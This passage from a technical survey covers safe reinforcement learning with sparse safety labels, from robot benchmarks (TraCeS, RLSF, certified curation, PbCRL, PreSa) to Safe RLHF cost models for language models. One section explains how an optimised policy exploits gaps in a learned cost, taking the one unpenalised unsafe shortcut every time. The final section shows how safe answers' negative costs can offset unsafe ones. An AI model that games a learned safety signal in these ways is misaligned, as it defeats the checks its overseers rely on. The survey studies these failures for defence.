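The last column gives the cost of each step, −ln q_t. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, the form a CMDP requires. The five costs add up to 1.69, which is −ln 0.18 up to rounding. Low and colleagues want a share d of episodes, usually 90%, to be acceptable, so they set the budget for the average total cost to −ln d, or about 0.105 for d = 0.9. PPO with a Lagrange multiplier can then train the policy.

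This budget is stricter than the original requirement because the average of logarithms is never higher than the logarithm of the average. Suppose the network is almost certain that some episodes violate the constraint and gives each a total cost of 7, while all others have a cost of 0. The budget then permits only 1.5% of episodes to be violations of this kind, while the original requirement permits 10%. Low and colleagues also derive a bound on this gap, but it becomes very loose for long episodes.

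A step's credit can depend on what happened before it. The network carries a summary of the episode so far from step to step, so it can learn that the 26th second outside the lane is worse than the first. The policy also receives this summary as an input, for the same reason that Sauté RL adds the remaining budget to the state.

### Labels and environment steps

TraCeS improves sample efficiency only by reducing the number of labels it needs, not the number of steps the agent takes in its environment. On the Circle tasks, it trained for 10 million steps, or 20,000 episodes of 500 steps, as long as the agents that received the true cost. The evaluator labelled 5,830 of these episodes on one task, or 29%. When Low and colleagues capped the number of labelled episodes at 1,000, the share fell to 5%, but the agent still took 10 million steps. If each step wears out a robot or risks an accident,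 labelling fewer episodes doesn't reduce the wear or the risk. TraCeS also learns from violations that have already happened, and Low and colleagues acknowledge that early training can be unsafe.

The number of labelled episodes understates the supervision. In the main experiments, each labelled episode had a label at every 20th step, or every fifth step in the shorter tasks, so 1,000 labelled episodes of 1,000 steps contain up to 50,000 labels. A person would only have to mark the first violation in an episode, since that determines all its labels, but finding it takes more attention than judging the episode as a whole. *Redistribution-based Cost Inference Improves Sparse Safe Offline RL* (2026) has an expert stop a recording at the first violation and then spreads the resulting cost over individual steps.

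The count also leaves out the labelled recordings that Low and colleagues used to pretrain the network. After pretraining, the network correctly classified between 89% and 97% of labelled recordings it had not seen. When the network was not pretrained, the agents still stayed within the budget on all four tasks tested but earned less reward.

### TraCeS compared with a known cost

Low and colleagues tested TraCeS on 12 simulated tasks. The true cost was 1 for each unsafe step, and the hidden limit was 25. Each table entry gives the average reward over eight runs, with the average true cost in brackets.

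| Task | PPO with multiplier, true cost | TraCeS | Labelled episodes | TraCeS, 1,000 labelled episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point Circle 1 | 46.6 (21.5) | 43.2 (16.2) | 5,830 | 41.4 (23.6) |
| Point Circle 2 | 41.7 (29.1) | 41.1 (19.8) | 5,465 | 39.5 (22.1) |
| Car Circle 1 | 18.3 (23.5) | 17.4 (11.3) | 4,005 | 15.8 (13.3) |
| Car Circle 2 | 16.2 (28.3) | 15.2 (11.9) | 4,341 | 15.1 (22.6) |
| Ant | 3,313 (14.4) | 2,885 (19.5) | 4,657 | 2,522 (16.3) |
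| HalfCheetah | 3,008 (2.1) | 2,373 (22.4) | 2,749 | 2,086 (21.3) |
| Hopper | 1,046 (29.1) | 1,611 (17.1) | 2,993 | 1,426 (18.0) |
| Walker2d | 2,682 (10.3) | 2,211 (24.1) | 5,735 | 1,657 (22.6) |
| Ant Run | 684 (25.4) | 591 (21.4) | 6,521 | 494 (23.0) |
| Ball Run | 580 (17.8) | 457 (24.7) | 2,627 | 414 (24.3) |
| Car Run | 578 (22.0) | 568 (23.3) | 8,832 | 566 (21.4) |
| Drone Run | 459 (33.2) | 440 (13.6) | 3,494 | 423 (7.8) |

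With TraCeS, the average cost was below 25 on every task, even with only 1,000 labelled episodes. The agent that received the true cost exceeded 25 on five tasks, probably because of the multiplier, since a refined multiplier method with the same true cost exceeded 25 on only one. On every task except Hopper, TraCeS earned between 79% and 99% of the reward that PPO earned with the true cost, and between 62% and 98% when it had only 1,000 labelled episodes. Using fewer labels therefore mostly reduced reward and hardly changed safety.

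The target for TraCeS is that 90% of episodes stay within the cost limit of 25, and an average cost below 25 does not show that it met this target. On Walker2d the average was 24.1, but many episodes could have exceeded 25 while others stayed well below it. Low and colleagues do not report the share of acceptable episodes for these tasks.

The product of credits seems to matter. A simpler network that estimated a cost for each step and a limit for the total exceeded 25 on seven of the 12 tasks, although it had more labelled episodes than TraCeS on ten of them. It cannot uniquely determine its two estimates, because adding the same amount to the total cost and the limit leaves every prediction unchanged.

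RLSF was tested on eight of these tasks and was given the limit. Its cost was usually lower than that of TraCeS and exceeded 25 only on Car Circle 1, but it earned less reward on six of the eight tasks. The two methods are hard to compare from these results because RLSF received the same labels as TraCeS. Those labels changed to "unsafe" only after the total cost had passed 25, whereas RLSF assumes that a single unsafe state is enough for an "unsafe" label.

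Low and colleagues also tried 5,000 episodes with a single label at the end of each. The average cost was 16.6 on Ant and 6.2 on Car Run, but 26.6 on Ant Run and 50.8 on HalfCheetah. So whole-episode labels can be enough for some tasks, but part of TraCeS's success comes from the additional labels within episodes.

### Mistaken labels and human evaluators

Purely random mistakes do little harm to RLSF's counting if there are enough labels. If the evaluator gets 10% of all labels wrong, the share for the stretch of floor in the earlier example rises from 5% to 0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1 = 14%, while the hazard's share falls from 100% to 90%. Both remain on the correct side of 50%. But if an evaluator consistently overlooks brief touches of a vase, the agent's data will show those touches as safe, and more labels from the same person will not correct the error.

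Low and colleagues flipped labels at random on four tasks, with 1,000 labelled episodes each. They conclude that TraCeS is robust to moderate noise, which is true of three tasks. At an error rate of 10%, Ant, Ant Run and Car Run still had average costs below 25, though Ant Run's reward fell from 494 to 364. Hopper's average cost rose from 18 to 34 at an error rate of only 5%, and to 49 at 20%. Low and colleagues did not test the consistent mistakes that a tired or inattentive person might make.

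The only TraCeS experiment with a human evaluator was small. A person watched the simulated half-cheetah and rejected an episode if the robot fell within 150 steps. Each method trained on 100 labelled episodes per run, with the task reward switched off. The evaluator then judged ten new episodes from each of three runs per method, without knowing which method had produced them. The robot stayed upright in 20 of 30 episodes with TraCeS, 15 with RLSF and 10 with the simpler network. With so few episodes, the lead over RLSF could be luck. The study shows that TraCeS can learn from a person's labels. It doesn't show how TraCeS handles judgements that people disagree about, because code could detect a fall from the robot's angle. Chirra and colleagues tested RLSF without human evaluators and name this as a limitation.

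Evaluators can also say which of two episodes is safer instead of judging each one separately. However, *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) points out that two cost functions can rank all episodes identically even when a policy meets the budget under one and exceeds it under the other.

### Exploiting errors in the learned cost

A learned cost can be accurate on average and still fail badly once an agent optimises against it. Suppose there are 100 equally rewarding shortcuts through hazards, and the learned cost is positive for 99 of them. If the agent chose shortcuts at random, the cost would miss one violation in a hundred. But training lowers the probability of every shortcut with a positive cost, so the agent ends up taking the remaining one in every episode. Every episode is then unsafe, yet the inferred cost is zero. *Towards Safe World Models*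 (2026) describes the same mechanism in planning, where a search for the best predicted outcome tends to select plans whose outcomes the model overestimates.

Raising the Lagrange multiplier does not solve this. *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026) gives an example with two actions and a budget of zero. The unsafe action has a true cost of 1, but the learned model was trained without examples of the unsafe event and predicts a cost of 0 for both actions. Real costs keep exceeding the budget, so the multiplier grows without limit. But the policy ranks actions by reward minus the multiplier times the *predicted* cost. The penalty term stays at zero however large the multiplier gets, so the unsafe action keeps its advantage. In RLSF and TraCeS, the multiplier also depends on the inferred cost, so it would not rise.

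Only new labels can reveal such an error. Both methods keep requesting them during training, which should correct many underestimates because the policy visits the states where the estimated cost is too low. But the evaluator has to see those episodes. RLSF shows the evaluator only episodes with enough novel states, so it may skip a violation in familiar states. TraCeS selects the episodes whose estimated total cost varies most relative to its size, so it may skip an unsafe episode that it confidently rates as safe.

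Using some labels on randomly chosen episodes could reveal these errors, and the drawback appears small. When Low and colleagues chose all 1,000 episodes at random, TraCeS still stayed within the limit on ten of the 12 tasks. But the average cost rose to about 31 on Hopper and Ball Run, so random selection works better as a check on the targeted labels than as a replacement for them.

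## Safety comparisons and a few labels: learning from recorded data without a cost signal

RLSF and TraCeS collect labels while the agent trains, so the agent must keep producing new episodes, including unsafe ones. A company that runs delivery robots may have thousands of recorded trips and good reasons not to run an untrained policy on the pavement. Learning from a fixed set of recordings is called *offline* reinforcement learning, and most offline methods for safe behaviour need a safety cost for every recorded step.

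If nobody logged a cost, people can still watch the recordings and judge them. The simplest way to use their judgements is *behaviour cloning*, which trains a policy to choose the same actions as the recordings. Cloning every recording also copies the unsafe behaviour, so the main problem is choosing which recordings to copy.

### Which clip is safer?

People often find it easier to compare two clips than to score one. In the usual model of such comparisons, the Bradley-Terry model, every state s has a safety value V(s), and the score S of a clip is the sum of its states' values. The probability that an evaluator judges clip A safer than clip B is a logistic function of the difference between their scores:

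$$P(A \text{ safer than } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(S(A)-S(B))}}$$

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the evaluator picks A 73% of the time. If their scores are equal, the evaluator picks each one half the time. Training adjusts V, usually a neural network, until these probabilities fit the recorded answers.

The formula uses only differences between scores. If all clips have 30 steps and we add 0.1 to the value of every state, every score rises by 3 and no prediction changes. The comparisons therefore can't show where safe ends and unsafe begins. A car driving 30 km/h over the speed limit is safer than one driving 50 km/h over it, but an evaluator who only compares clips has no way to report that both are speeding.

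The comparisons do not determine how large the differences in safety are either. If the safer clip wins every comparison, doubling all the scores improves the model's fit, so the spread of the scores depends on how consistent the answers are rather than on how much damage the behaviour does. To find the boundary, someone has to label at least some episodes as safe or unsafe.

### Ranking episodes and checking a random sample

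In *Certified Safety Curation*, Haroon and Fleming (2026) use comparisons to rank the episodes and a small number of labels to decide where to cut off the ranking. For each task, they train V on 1,000 pairs of 30-step clips and score every recorded episode by the average value of its states. They then draw 200 episodes at random from the whole dataset and label each by whether its total cost exceeded the budget. They use a statistical test on these labels to determine how many of the top-ranked episodes to keep, then train a policy on those episodes by behavior cloning.

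They select whole episodes because giving more weight to safe steps can fail even when the values are exact. Suppose a robot passes through a corridor and can act safely or riskily at each step. In 20% of the recordings an expert always acts safely, and in the rest the robot acts safely 70% of the time. At each step, 76% of the recorded actions are safe, so a policy that clones all recordings has a 0.76²⁰ ≈ 0.4% chance of completing 20 steps without a risky action. Counting each safe action 20 times raises this to 73%, but over 1,000 steps the chance is still practically zero. A policy that clones only the episodes without risky actions is safe at every step.

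Selecting safe clips also worked badly, keeping the policy within the budget on only two of 15 tasks. A clip that ends just before a crash contains no violation, so a policy that clones it may learn the actions that lead to the crash.

### What a random sample can rule out

If 5% of the episodes in a large dataset are unsafe, 59 randomly chosen episodes are all safe with probability 0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.048. The probability is even lower if more than 5% are unsafe. So someone who labels 59 random episodes and finds them all safe can rule out an unsafe share of 5% or more at 95% confidence. With 58 episodes, the probability at a 5% unsafe share is 0.051, slightly too high for 95% confidence.

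The sample must be random. If someone picked the 59 episodes because they looked typical, the calculation would not apply.

The calculation also treats the dataset as infinite. In a real dataset, each safe episode that the evaluator removes leaves a slightly larger share of unsafe ones among the rest. If 50 of 1,000 episodes are unsafe, the probability of drawing 59 safe ones is 0.044. Haroon and Fleming's test uses such exact probabilities. For a selection of N episodes, of which m have labels and k of those are unsafe, it calculates

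$$p = \sum_{i=0}^{k} \frac{\binom{K}{i}\binom{N-K}{m-i}}{\binom{N}{m}}, \qquad K = \lfloor \alpha N \rfloor + 1$$

Here α is the largest acceptable unsafe share, and K is the smallest number of unsafe episodes that would put the selection above that share. The result p is the chance of finding k or fewer unsafe episodes in the sample if the selection contains K unsafe episodes. The selection passes if p is at most δ, the accepted risk of error.

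Haroon and Fleming set α to 25% and δ to 10%, which is much more lenient than the example with 59 labels. One reason is that only labels inside the selection count. The first selection they test, the top 15% of the ranking, contains about 30 of the 200 labelled episodes. A selection of a few hundred episodes can pass with up to four of those 30 labelled unsafe. No task passed with α at 5%. Even 30 safe labels would not be enough at that level, since they would occur about 21% of the time when 5% of the episodes are unsafe.

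If the top 15% passes, the procedure tests the top 20%, and so on up to the top 70%. It stops at the first failure and keeps the last selection that passed. Running several tests doesn't increase the chance of an error here, as it usually would. To certify a selection that is too unsafe, the procedure must pass the earliest such selection on its list, and the chance of that is at most 10%.

The guarantee does not depend on how well the comparisons rank the episodes. When the researchers reversed up to 30% of the comparisons, the ranking got worse, but the rate of false certificates stayed within 10%. Errors in the 200 labels are more serious. If an evaluator overlooks half of the unsafe episodes, a selection that is 40% unsafe appears to be 20% unsafe.

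The 10% limit also applies to all possible samples, including those that lead to no certificate, so more than 10% of the certificates issued can be wrong. If half of all samples lead to a certificate, as many as 0.1/0.5 = 20% of the certificates could be wrong. On the Ant task, where the top-ranked episodes were too unsafe, fewer than 1% of simulated samples produced a certificate, and all of those certificates were wrong. Haroon and Fleming therefore recommend estimating how often a dataset would pass and reporting this rate with the certificate. The same formula predicts how many labels a team needs. On the Point robot's easier Goal task, 200 labels lead to a certificate about two-thirds of the time, and raising this to 90% takes at least 360 labels.

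### Results without a cost at every step

The test tasks come from DSRL, a public collection of recorded episodes from simulated robots. Five of the 15 tasks have a speed limit and a cost budget of 20, and the other ten are navigation tasks with a budget of 25. The table shows the number of tasks on which the trained policy's average cost stayed within the budget.

| Method | Safety information per task | Tasks within budget |
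|---|---|---|
| Clone all recordings | none | 2 |
| CPL, which trains a policy directly on comparisons | 1,000 comparisons | 4 |
| Certified safety curation | 1,000 comparisons, 200 labels | 12 |
| Clone episodes chosen by a classifier | 200 labels | 11 |
| BC-Safe, which clones all episodes within the budget | a label for every episode | 12 |
| CDT | true cost of every step | 5 |
| CPQ | true cost of every step | 4 |
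| COptiDICE | true cost of every step | 2 |

How well a method uses the information seems to matter more here than how much it has. The three methods that read the cost of every step try to improve on the recorded behaviour, while the cloning methods stay close to episodes that were already safe. This caution lowers the reward. On the easier Point Goal task, certified curation earned a reward of 7.2, compared with 10.4 for BC-Safe and 17.5 for cloning everything. On the easier Point Button task its reward was −0.1, so the policy was safe but useless. CDT, a sequence model that takes a target cost as an input, earned more than certified curation on every task where it was safe.

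Only four of the 15 tasks received a certificate. On the others, the procedure fell back on a cautious selection without a guarantee, and eight of the resulting policies still stayed within the budget. When CDT trained on the certified selections from the four tasks, it stayed within the budget in all 36 runs. When it trained on all the data, it exceeded the budget by nearly 50% on two of those tasks.

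The comparisons added little. The classifier trained on 200 labels was safe on only one fewer task, and when the researchers used 100 labels for training and 100 for the test, it received certificates about as often. Comparisons leave all the labels free for the test, which helps if labels are much harder to obtain than comparisons.

Every comparison and label came from the benchmark's own cost function rather than from people. Haroon and Fleming also used this function to help choose the clips, drawing them from the quarter of episodes with the highest cost and the quarter with the lowest, and skipping ties. A team without a cost signal could not choose its pairs this way, and many randomly chosen pairs would show two equally harmless clips. The results therefore show how much a learner can do with accurate judgements of well-chosen clips, but not whether people can provide such judgements.

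### Safe data and safe policies

The certificate limits the share of unsafe episodes in the data, but not the cost of the policy trained on that data. On the Swimmer task, 14.5% of the selected episodes were unsafe, but the cloned policy had an average cost of 59 against a budget of 20. BC-Safe trains only on safe episodes, yet it exceeded the budget on three tasks.

Cloning errors can cause this gap. A small mistake takes the robot to a state that the recordings don't cover, where it is more likely to make another mistake. If the cost per step is at most 1, a standard bound on the extra cost is 2T²ε, where T is the length of the episode and ε is the average difference between the policy's action probabilities and those in the data. With 1,000 steps and a difference of only 0.00001, the bound is 20, which is the entire budget for Swimmer.

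The certificate also does not measure how far an episode exceeds its budget. If a quarter of the selected episodes have a cost of 200 and the rest have none, the selection meets the 25% limit, but its average cost is 50. If every selected episode has a cost of 26 and the budget is 25, the selection fails completely, although a policy that copies it might need only a small improvement.

A direct guarantee about the policy requires running it. Haroon and Fleming ran 100 test episodes for each policy, with five policies per task, and calculated 90% confidence upper limits on the share of episodes over budget. When they pooled the episodes from all 15 tasks, the limit was 22% for certified curation, 24% for BC-Safe and 63% for cloning everything. Using the costs from 2,000 more episodes per policy, they could confirm that the *average* cost was within budget on ten tasks. These tests need no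 assumptions about cloning errors, but they take place after training, and running them on a real robot could cause actual safety violations.

### Adding a zero point to the learned cost

Labels can also help to train a cost model instead of checking a dataset. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* treats each label as a comparison with an imaginary episode that lies exactly on the limit. The model assigns that episode a cost of zero. If C is the learned total cost of a real episode, then

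$$P(\text{safe}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{C}}$$

Safe episodes should have negative costs and unsafe ones positive costs. With these labels, adding a constant to every cost changes the predictions, so the labels fix the boundary between safe and unsafe episodes, which comparisons alone do not determine.

But a correct boundary isn't enough for a CMDP, which limits the average cost. Suppose nine out of ten episodes are 1 unit below the limit and the tenth is 15 above it. The average is then (−9 + 15)/10 = 0.6 units above the limit, so the policy violates the constraint. A model that puts the tenth episode only 5 units above the limit still gets every label and comparison right, but its average is 0.4 units below the limit, so the policy appears to satisfy the constraint. Such underestimates are likely in robot tasks because one failure often leads to more. For example, a robot that has hit an obstacle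 may stay in contact with it and keep incurring costs.

The paper's method, PbCRL, counteracts this with a *dead zone* of width δ, which here is a distance in cost, not an error rate. For unsafe episodes, training uses C − δ instead of C, which pushes their costs further above zero. With δ = 1, an unsafe episode with a learned cost of 0.5 gets a 38% probability of being unsafe rather than 62%, so training raises its cost more strongly.

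PbCRL first trains the cost model on recorded episodes. It then trains the policy in a simulator, with a Lagrange multiplier on the learned cost, while an evaluator labels small batches of the policy's new episodes. The next table shows average rewards, with true costs in brackets, for PbCRL and for the same kind of policy training using either the true cost or a cost from the plain logistic model.

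| Task (cost limit) | True cost | PbCRL | Plain logistic model |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah (5) | 2,619 (4.8) | 2,367 (4.7) | 2,494 (5.6) |
| Walker2d (5) | 3,057 (4.9) | 2,659 (4.6) | 2,807 (4.9) |
| Humanoid (5) | 5,876 (5.0) | 5,247 (4.9) | 5,948 (5.9) |
| Goal (20) | 23.5 (20.7) | 23.4 (18.5) | 24.3 (27.0) |
| Push (35) | 4.8 (36.2) | 3.2 (34.9) | 4.1 (41.9) |
| Button (40) | 9.0 (38.3) | 8.7 (37.5) | 9.0 (50.8) |

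PbCRL stayed within the limit on all six tasks and earned between 67% and almost 100% as much reward as the agent with the true cost. The plain model exceeded the limit on five tasks, by up to 35%.

The paper proves that the dead zone corrects the learned costs of unsafe episodes in the right direction, by raising them, but not that it raises them by the right amount. The amount depends on the dead zone's width, which has to be tuned, and a width of 2 made the agent too cautious. During policy training, PbCRL adjusts the width until the model predicts the same share of unsafe episodes as the evaluator finds. That share still doesn't measure how far unsafe episodes exceed the limit.

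The extra labels during training also mattered. With a cost model trained only on the recordings, the average cost was 22.7 on Goal and 37.5 on Push, above the limits of 20 and 35. The experiments assume that the evaluator makes no mistakes.

### Training a policy directly on safety labels

Errors in a learned cost model can degrade the policy trained on it, so another option is to train without one. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (Gong, Varakantham and Kumar, 2025) does this using only recorded data. In its method, PreSa, comparisons show which of two segments does the task better, and a yes-or-no label on each segment provides all the safety information.

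PreSa first clones all the recordings to obtain a reference policy, π_ref. It then gives each segment a score that measures how much more likely the new policy π is to repeat the segment's actions:

$$\psi = \beta \sum_t \log \frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

where β is a scaling factor. If β is 1 and the new policy doubles the probability of each action in a five-step segment, the score is 5 × ln 2 ≈ 3.5. Safe segments should score above the average and unsafe ones below it. A logistic function turns the distance from the average into the probability of the correct label, and a Lagrange multiplier keeps the mean of these probabilities above a threshold while the policy learns from the task comparisons. The policy thus becomes less likely to repeat any action in an unsafe segment, even the harmless ones, unless safe segments also contain them.

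Gong and colleagues tested PreSa on 38 DSRL tasks, using 10,000 pairs of segments and 20,000 safety labels per task. A script produced the labels from the true costs. It scaled the episode's cost limit to the segment's length, so a 50-step segment from a 1,000-step episode with a limit of 40 counted as safe if its cost was at most 2. In the table, rewards are scaled so that 0 and 1 are roughly the lowest and highest in the data.

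| Method | Tasks with average cost below the limit | Reward, Safety Gym (21 tasks) | Reward, BulletGym (8) | Reward, MetaDrive (9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PreSa | 31 | 0.25 | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| BC-Safe, true cost of each episode | 31 | 0.34 | 0.52 | 0.18 |
| CDT, true cost of every step | 21 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.42 |
| CDT, learned reward and cost | 11 | 0.32 | 0.59 | 0.37 |

PreSa was safe on as many tasks as BC-Safe. Its reward was higher than BC-Safe's in MetaDrive, a driving simulator, and lower with the simulated robots. PreSa sometimes far exceeded the cost limit, with an average cost of 4.1 times the limit for HalfCheetah and 5.9 times for Hopper. CDT became much less safe when it used learned rewards and costs, which supports the argument for training the policy directly.

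Some tasks needed fewer labels. On the BulletGym tasks, the average cost was twice the limit with 100 pairs, 1.09 times the limit with 500, and 0.84 times the limit with 2,000, close to the 0.81 times with all 10,000.

Gong and colleagues also collected judgements from people for two simulated driving tasks, crossing an intersection and making a U-turn. Human evaluators rated 87% of PreSa's episodes as safe for the intersection and 83% for the U-turn, compared with 80% and 73% for a policy trained on a single overall preference that mixed safety with task performance. These differences are uncertain because the evaluation used only ten episodes per approach across three training runs, but they are some evidence for asking about safety separately.

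### Safe demonstrations alone

The weakest supervision comes from recordings of safe behaviour with no unsafe examples. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2026) studies an agent that has such demonstrations and receives the task reward, but can't observe the safety cost or its limit.

A state that is absent from expert demonstrations may be unsafe, or it may be safe but unvisited. Suppose 50 demonstrations show a warehouse robot driving to the left of a shelf. The aisle on the right may have a fragile floor, or it may be safe and the expert had no reason to go there. Another 50 recordings of the left-hand route would not settle which.

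If the right-hand aisle is much shorter and the reward favours finishing quickly, an expert who avoided it probably had a reason. *Inverse constrained reinforcement learning* looks for constraints that explain why the expert gave up reward. But many constraints can explain the same behaviour. The whole aisle may be forbidden, or only one tile in the middle of it. Researchers therefore often look for the smallest set of constraints that fits. If the left-hand route is shorter, the expert gave up no reward by taking it, so the reward provides no evidence about whether the right-hand aisle is forbidden.

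Some methods train a classifier to estimate the probability that each step comes from the demonstrations, then multiply these probabilities over the episode. Papadopoulos and Vouros object that this is too strict. Even if every step has a probability of 0.99, an episode of 100 steps gets only 0.37, and one unfamiliar step can make the whole episode look unsafe. But a large reward can also lead the agent into states where the classifier is uncertain.

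Their method, SafeQIL, evaluates individual steps instead. The agent receives the task reward in familiar states, a penalty or nothing in unfamiliar ones, and a mixture of the two when the classifier is unsure. An agent that has strayed therefore has an incentive to return to familiar states, because doing so can raise its future reward.

SafeQIL also penalizes high value estimates for actions in unfamiliar states. It finds the most similar demonstrated state and uses the estimated value there as a ceiling. If the ceiling is 6 and an action in the unfamiliar state has an estimated value of 9, training adds a loss of (9 − 6)² = 9, which pushes the estimate down. If the estimate is 4, this loss is zero.

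The ceiling discourages the agent from taking a shortcut through the right-hand aisle, whether or not the floor is fragile. The ceiling also depends on how the method measures similarity. In the braking example, the states at 12 m/s and 13 m/s, both 10 m from the wall, are close together, but the car can stop in time only from 12 m/s. A demonstration at 12 m/s could therefore make the unrecoverable state at 13 m/s look familiar. SafeQIL also learns partly by acting in the environment, so the agent may enter an unsafe state during training without any signal that the state is unsafe.

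## Safe RLHF: a cost model trained on safety labels for language models

In most of the experiments so far, the evaluator was a script that read a simulator's true cost. A language model has no such simulator. Code can detect a forbidden word, but it can't determine whether an answer about medicines would help someone poison a relative. People have to judge the text, either by comparing answers or by labelling each one safe or unsafe.

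Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, collected both kinds of judgement and trained a model on them to produce a numerical cost. RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way to train chatbots on people's preferences. In its usual form, people compare two answers to the same prompt, a reward model learns to score answers to match these comparisons, and the language model learns to write answers that score higher. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, an action is the next token (a word or part of one), and an episode is one complete answer.

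A single comparison between two answers mixes helpfulness with safety. Dai and colleagues give the example of a user who asks how to become a serial killer. A detailed answer follows the instruction better than a refusal, but the refusal is safer. An annotator who can only say which answer is better has to decide how much each quality counts, and different annotators will weigh them differently.

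### Separate judgements of help and harm

Dai and colleagues therefore had annotators judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately. The annotators first checked each answer against 14 categories of harm, such as hate speech, privacy violations and self-harm, and labelled it safe only if it posed no risk in any of them. They then ranked the answers to each prompt once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. The scheme comes from an earlier dataset, *BeaverTails* (2023).

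Annotators agreed with one another 69% of the time on helpfulness and 67% on safety, a modest improvement over the 62% agreement when they gave one overall preference. About 200 people applied for the work, and the 70 who were hired had matched the researchers' answers at least 90% of the time in a test.

Each prompt received three to six answers, which gives 3 to 15 pairs. One public subset of the data, PKU-SafeRLHF-30K, has about 27,000 training pairs, each with two comparisons and a safety label for each answer. That makes 108,000 judgements if no answer appears twice. At 30 seconds per judgement, the labelling would take 900 hours. Dai and colleagues paid between $7.02 and $9.09 an hour, so wages would come to roughly $6,300 to $8,200, excluding any checking.

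RLSF needed 7.9 million labels for the Point Goal task, about 70 times as many as Safe RLHF. One likely reason is that Safe RLHF's cost model starts from a pretrained language model, LLaMA-7B, so it doesn't have to learn the meanings of words from the labels.

### One loss for comparisons and labels

For a pair in which annotators judged answer y₁ more harmful than y₂, the cost model C minimises

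$$L = -\log\sigma\big(C(y_1)-C(y_2)\big) \;-\; \log\sigma\big(s_1 C(y_1)\big) \;-\; \log\sigma\big(s_2 C(y_2)\big)$$

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function, and s is +1 for an answer labelled unsafe and −1 for one labelled safe. The first term is the Bradley-Terry model again, with the more harmful answer as the winner. The other two terms treat each label as a comparison with an imaginary answer whose cost is zero, an idea that PbCRL later applied to robots.

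Suppose y₁ is the detailed answer about serial killers, labelled unsafe, and y₂ is the refusal, labelled safe. The table gives the loss for two pairs of costs with the same difference.

| Term | Costs 3 and 1 | Costs 1 and −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Label on the detailed answer | 0.05 | 0.31 |
| Label on the refusal | 1.31 | 0.31 |
| Total | 1.49 | 0.75 |

Both pairs of costs put the answers in the right order, so the comparison term is the same. But in the first column the refusal has a positive cost, which contradicts its label and causes most of the loss. Training on the labels therefore lowers both costs until zero lies between them, while the comparison term keeps the answers in order.

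Comparisons alone would leave the zero point undetermined, as they did for the robot clips. With safety labels alone, the cost would mainly reflect how certain the model is that an answer is unsafe. A classifier may give a mild insult a high score because it is plainly offensive, and give instructions for making a poison a lower score because they are written like a chemistry lesson and are harder to recognise. A comparison between two such answers to the same prompt would correct their order.

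Dai and colleagues tested the output of a safety classifier as the cost, and it reduced harm much less than the combined cost model did. They also replaced the limit and its adjustable multiplier with a fixed weight on the cost, trying seven values from 0.01 to 100. None balanced helpfulness and safety as well as the adjustable multiplier did.

### Should the comparisons stay?

In *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) argue for training the cost model on labels alone, because a comparison between two harmless answers still pushes up the cost of one of them. For k answers there are k(k − 1)/2 comparisons but only k labels, so five answers give ten comparisons and five labels. Pandit and colleagues construct an example with five answers in which a safe answer ends up with a positive cost.

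However, the loss above includes both labels in every pair, so the ten comparisons come with 20 label terms. If the judgements are consistent, there are also costs that satisfy all of them. The conflict should therefore matter mainly when annotators contradict one another or the network can't fit every judgement.

Pandit and colleagues also found that the original cost model reacts to alarming words. In one example, a novelist asks how a character could pick a lock and is told that this isn't realistic without a lockpick and that the character should call a locksmith. The original model scores this harmless answer 0.80 and classifies it as unsafe, while their classifier scores it 0.05. They report that their classifier agrees with human safety judgements about 92% of the time, and that human evaluators preferred the resulting language model in about 60% of comparisons.

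This doesn't show that the comparisons caused the problem, because the new classifier also started from a newer language model and learned from a newly curated dataset, and the language model's training changed as well. The new labels are also stricter. They mark any information that could assist wrongdoing as unsafe, whatever the user's purpose, so even a locksmith's apprentice would be refused information that a burglar could use.

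### Training on the learned cost

Dai and colleagues wanted every answer to have a cost of zero or less. Because this is hard to enforce for all the answers a model might write, they limited the average:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}\big[R(x,y)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\big[C(x,y)\big] \le d$$

where x is the prompt, y is the answer and R is the reward model's helpfulness score. A Lagrange multiplier enforces the limit, as in Safety Gym, and a further penalty keeps the language model close to the one it started from. People supply labels and comparisons, but the optimiser receives a cost, and it can request that cost for millions of new answers without asking anyone.

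The cost model gives a whole answer a single score, like a trajectory label. In a 200-token answer, the first 199 tokens have a cost of zero and the last one has the cost of the whole answer. Some answers mix safe and unsafe parts. When researchers asked an early version of the language model about the ideal murder weapon, it refused, described several suitable weapons, and then refused again.

The researchers trained Alpaca-7B, a small chatbot that is very weak by today's standards, in three rounds. The limit d was 0 in the first round and −3 in the other two. Before the second and third rounds, they looked for prompts that still produced harmful answers and added them to the training data.

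Annotators judged 53.1% of Alpaca-7B's answers to the evaluation prompts harmful, compared with 2.5% of the final model's. The final model also gained 364 Elo points for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness. By the Elo formula, it would win about 89% of helpfulness comparisons with Alpaca-7B and 80% of harmlessness comparisons. This is strong evidence of improvement on prompts of this kind, but some of the evaluation prompts came from the same searches as the new training prompts.

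The cost model was less accurate. A version trained on data from all three rounds put 86% of answers on the correct side of zero and ranked 70% of pairs correctly. Other researchers still use this version, so its errors carry over to later work. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, uses it to compute the cost when training a new language model.

### Safe answers that pay for harmful ones

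Costs in Safety Gym are never negative, so a budget of zero rules out every violation. In Safe RLHF, safe answers have negative costs that can offset the positive costs of unsafe ones, so the average can be zero or less even when some answers are unsafe. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call this "safety compensation" in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. In their example, two answers have costs of −10 and 5. The average is −2.5, which meets a limit of zero although the second answer is unsafe. A limit of −3 would reject this pair but accept costs of −11 and 5.

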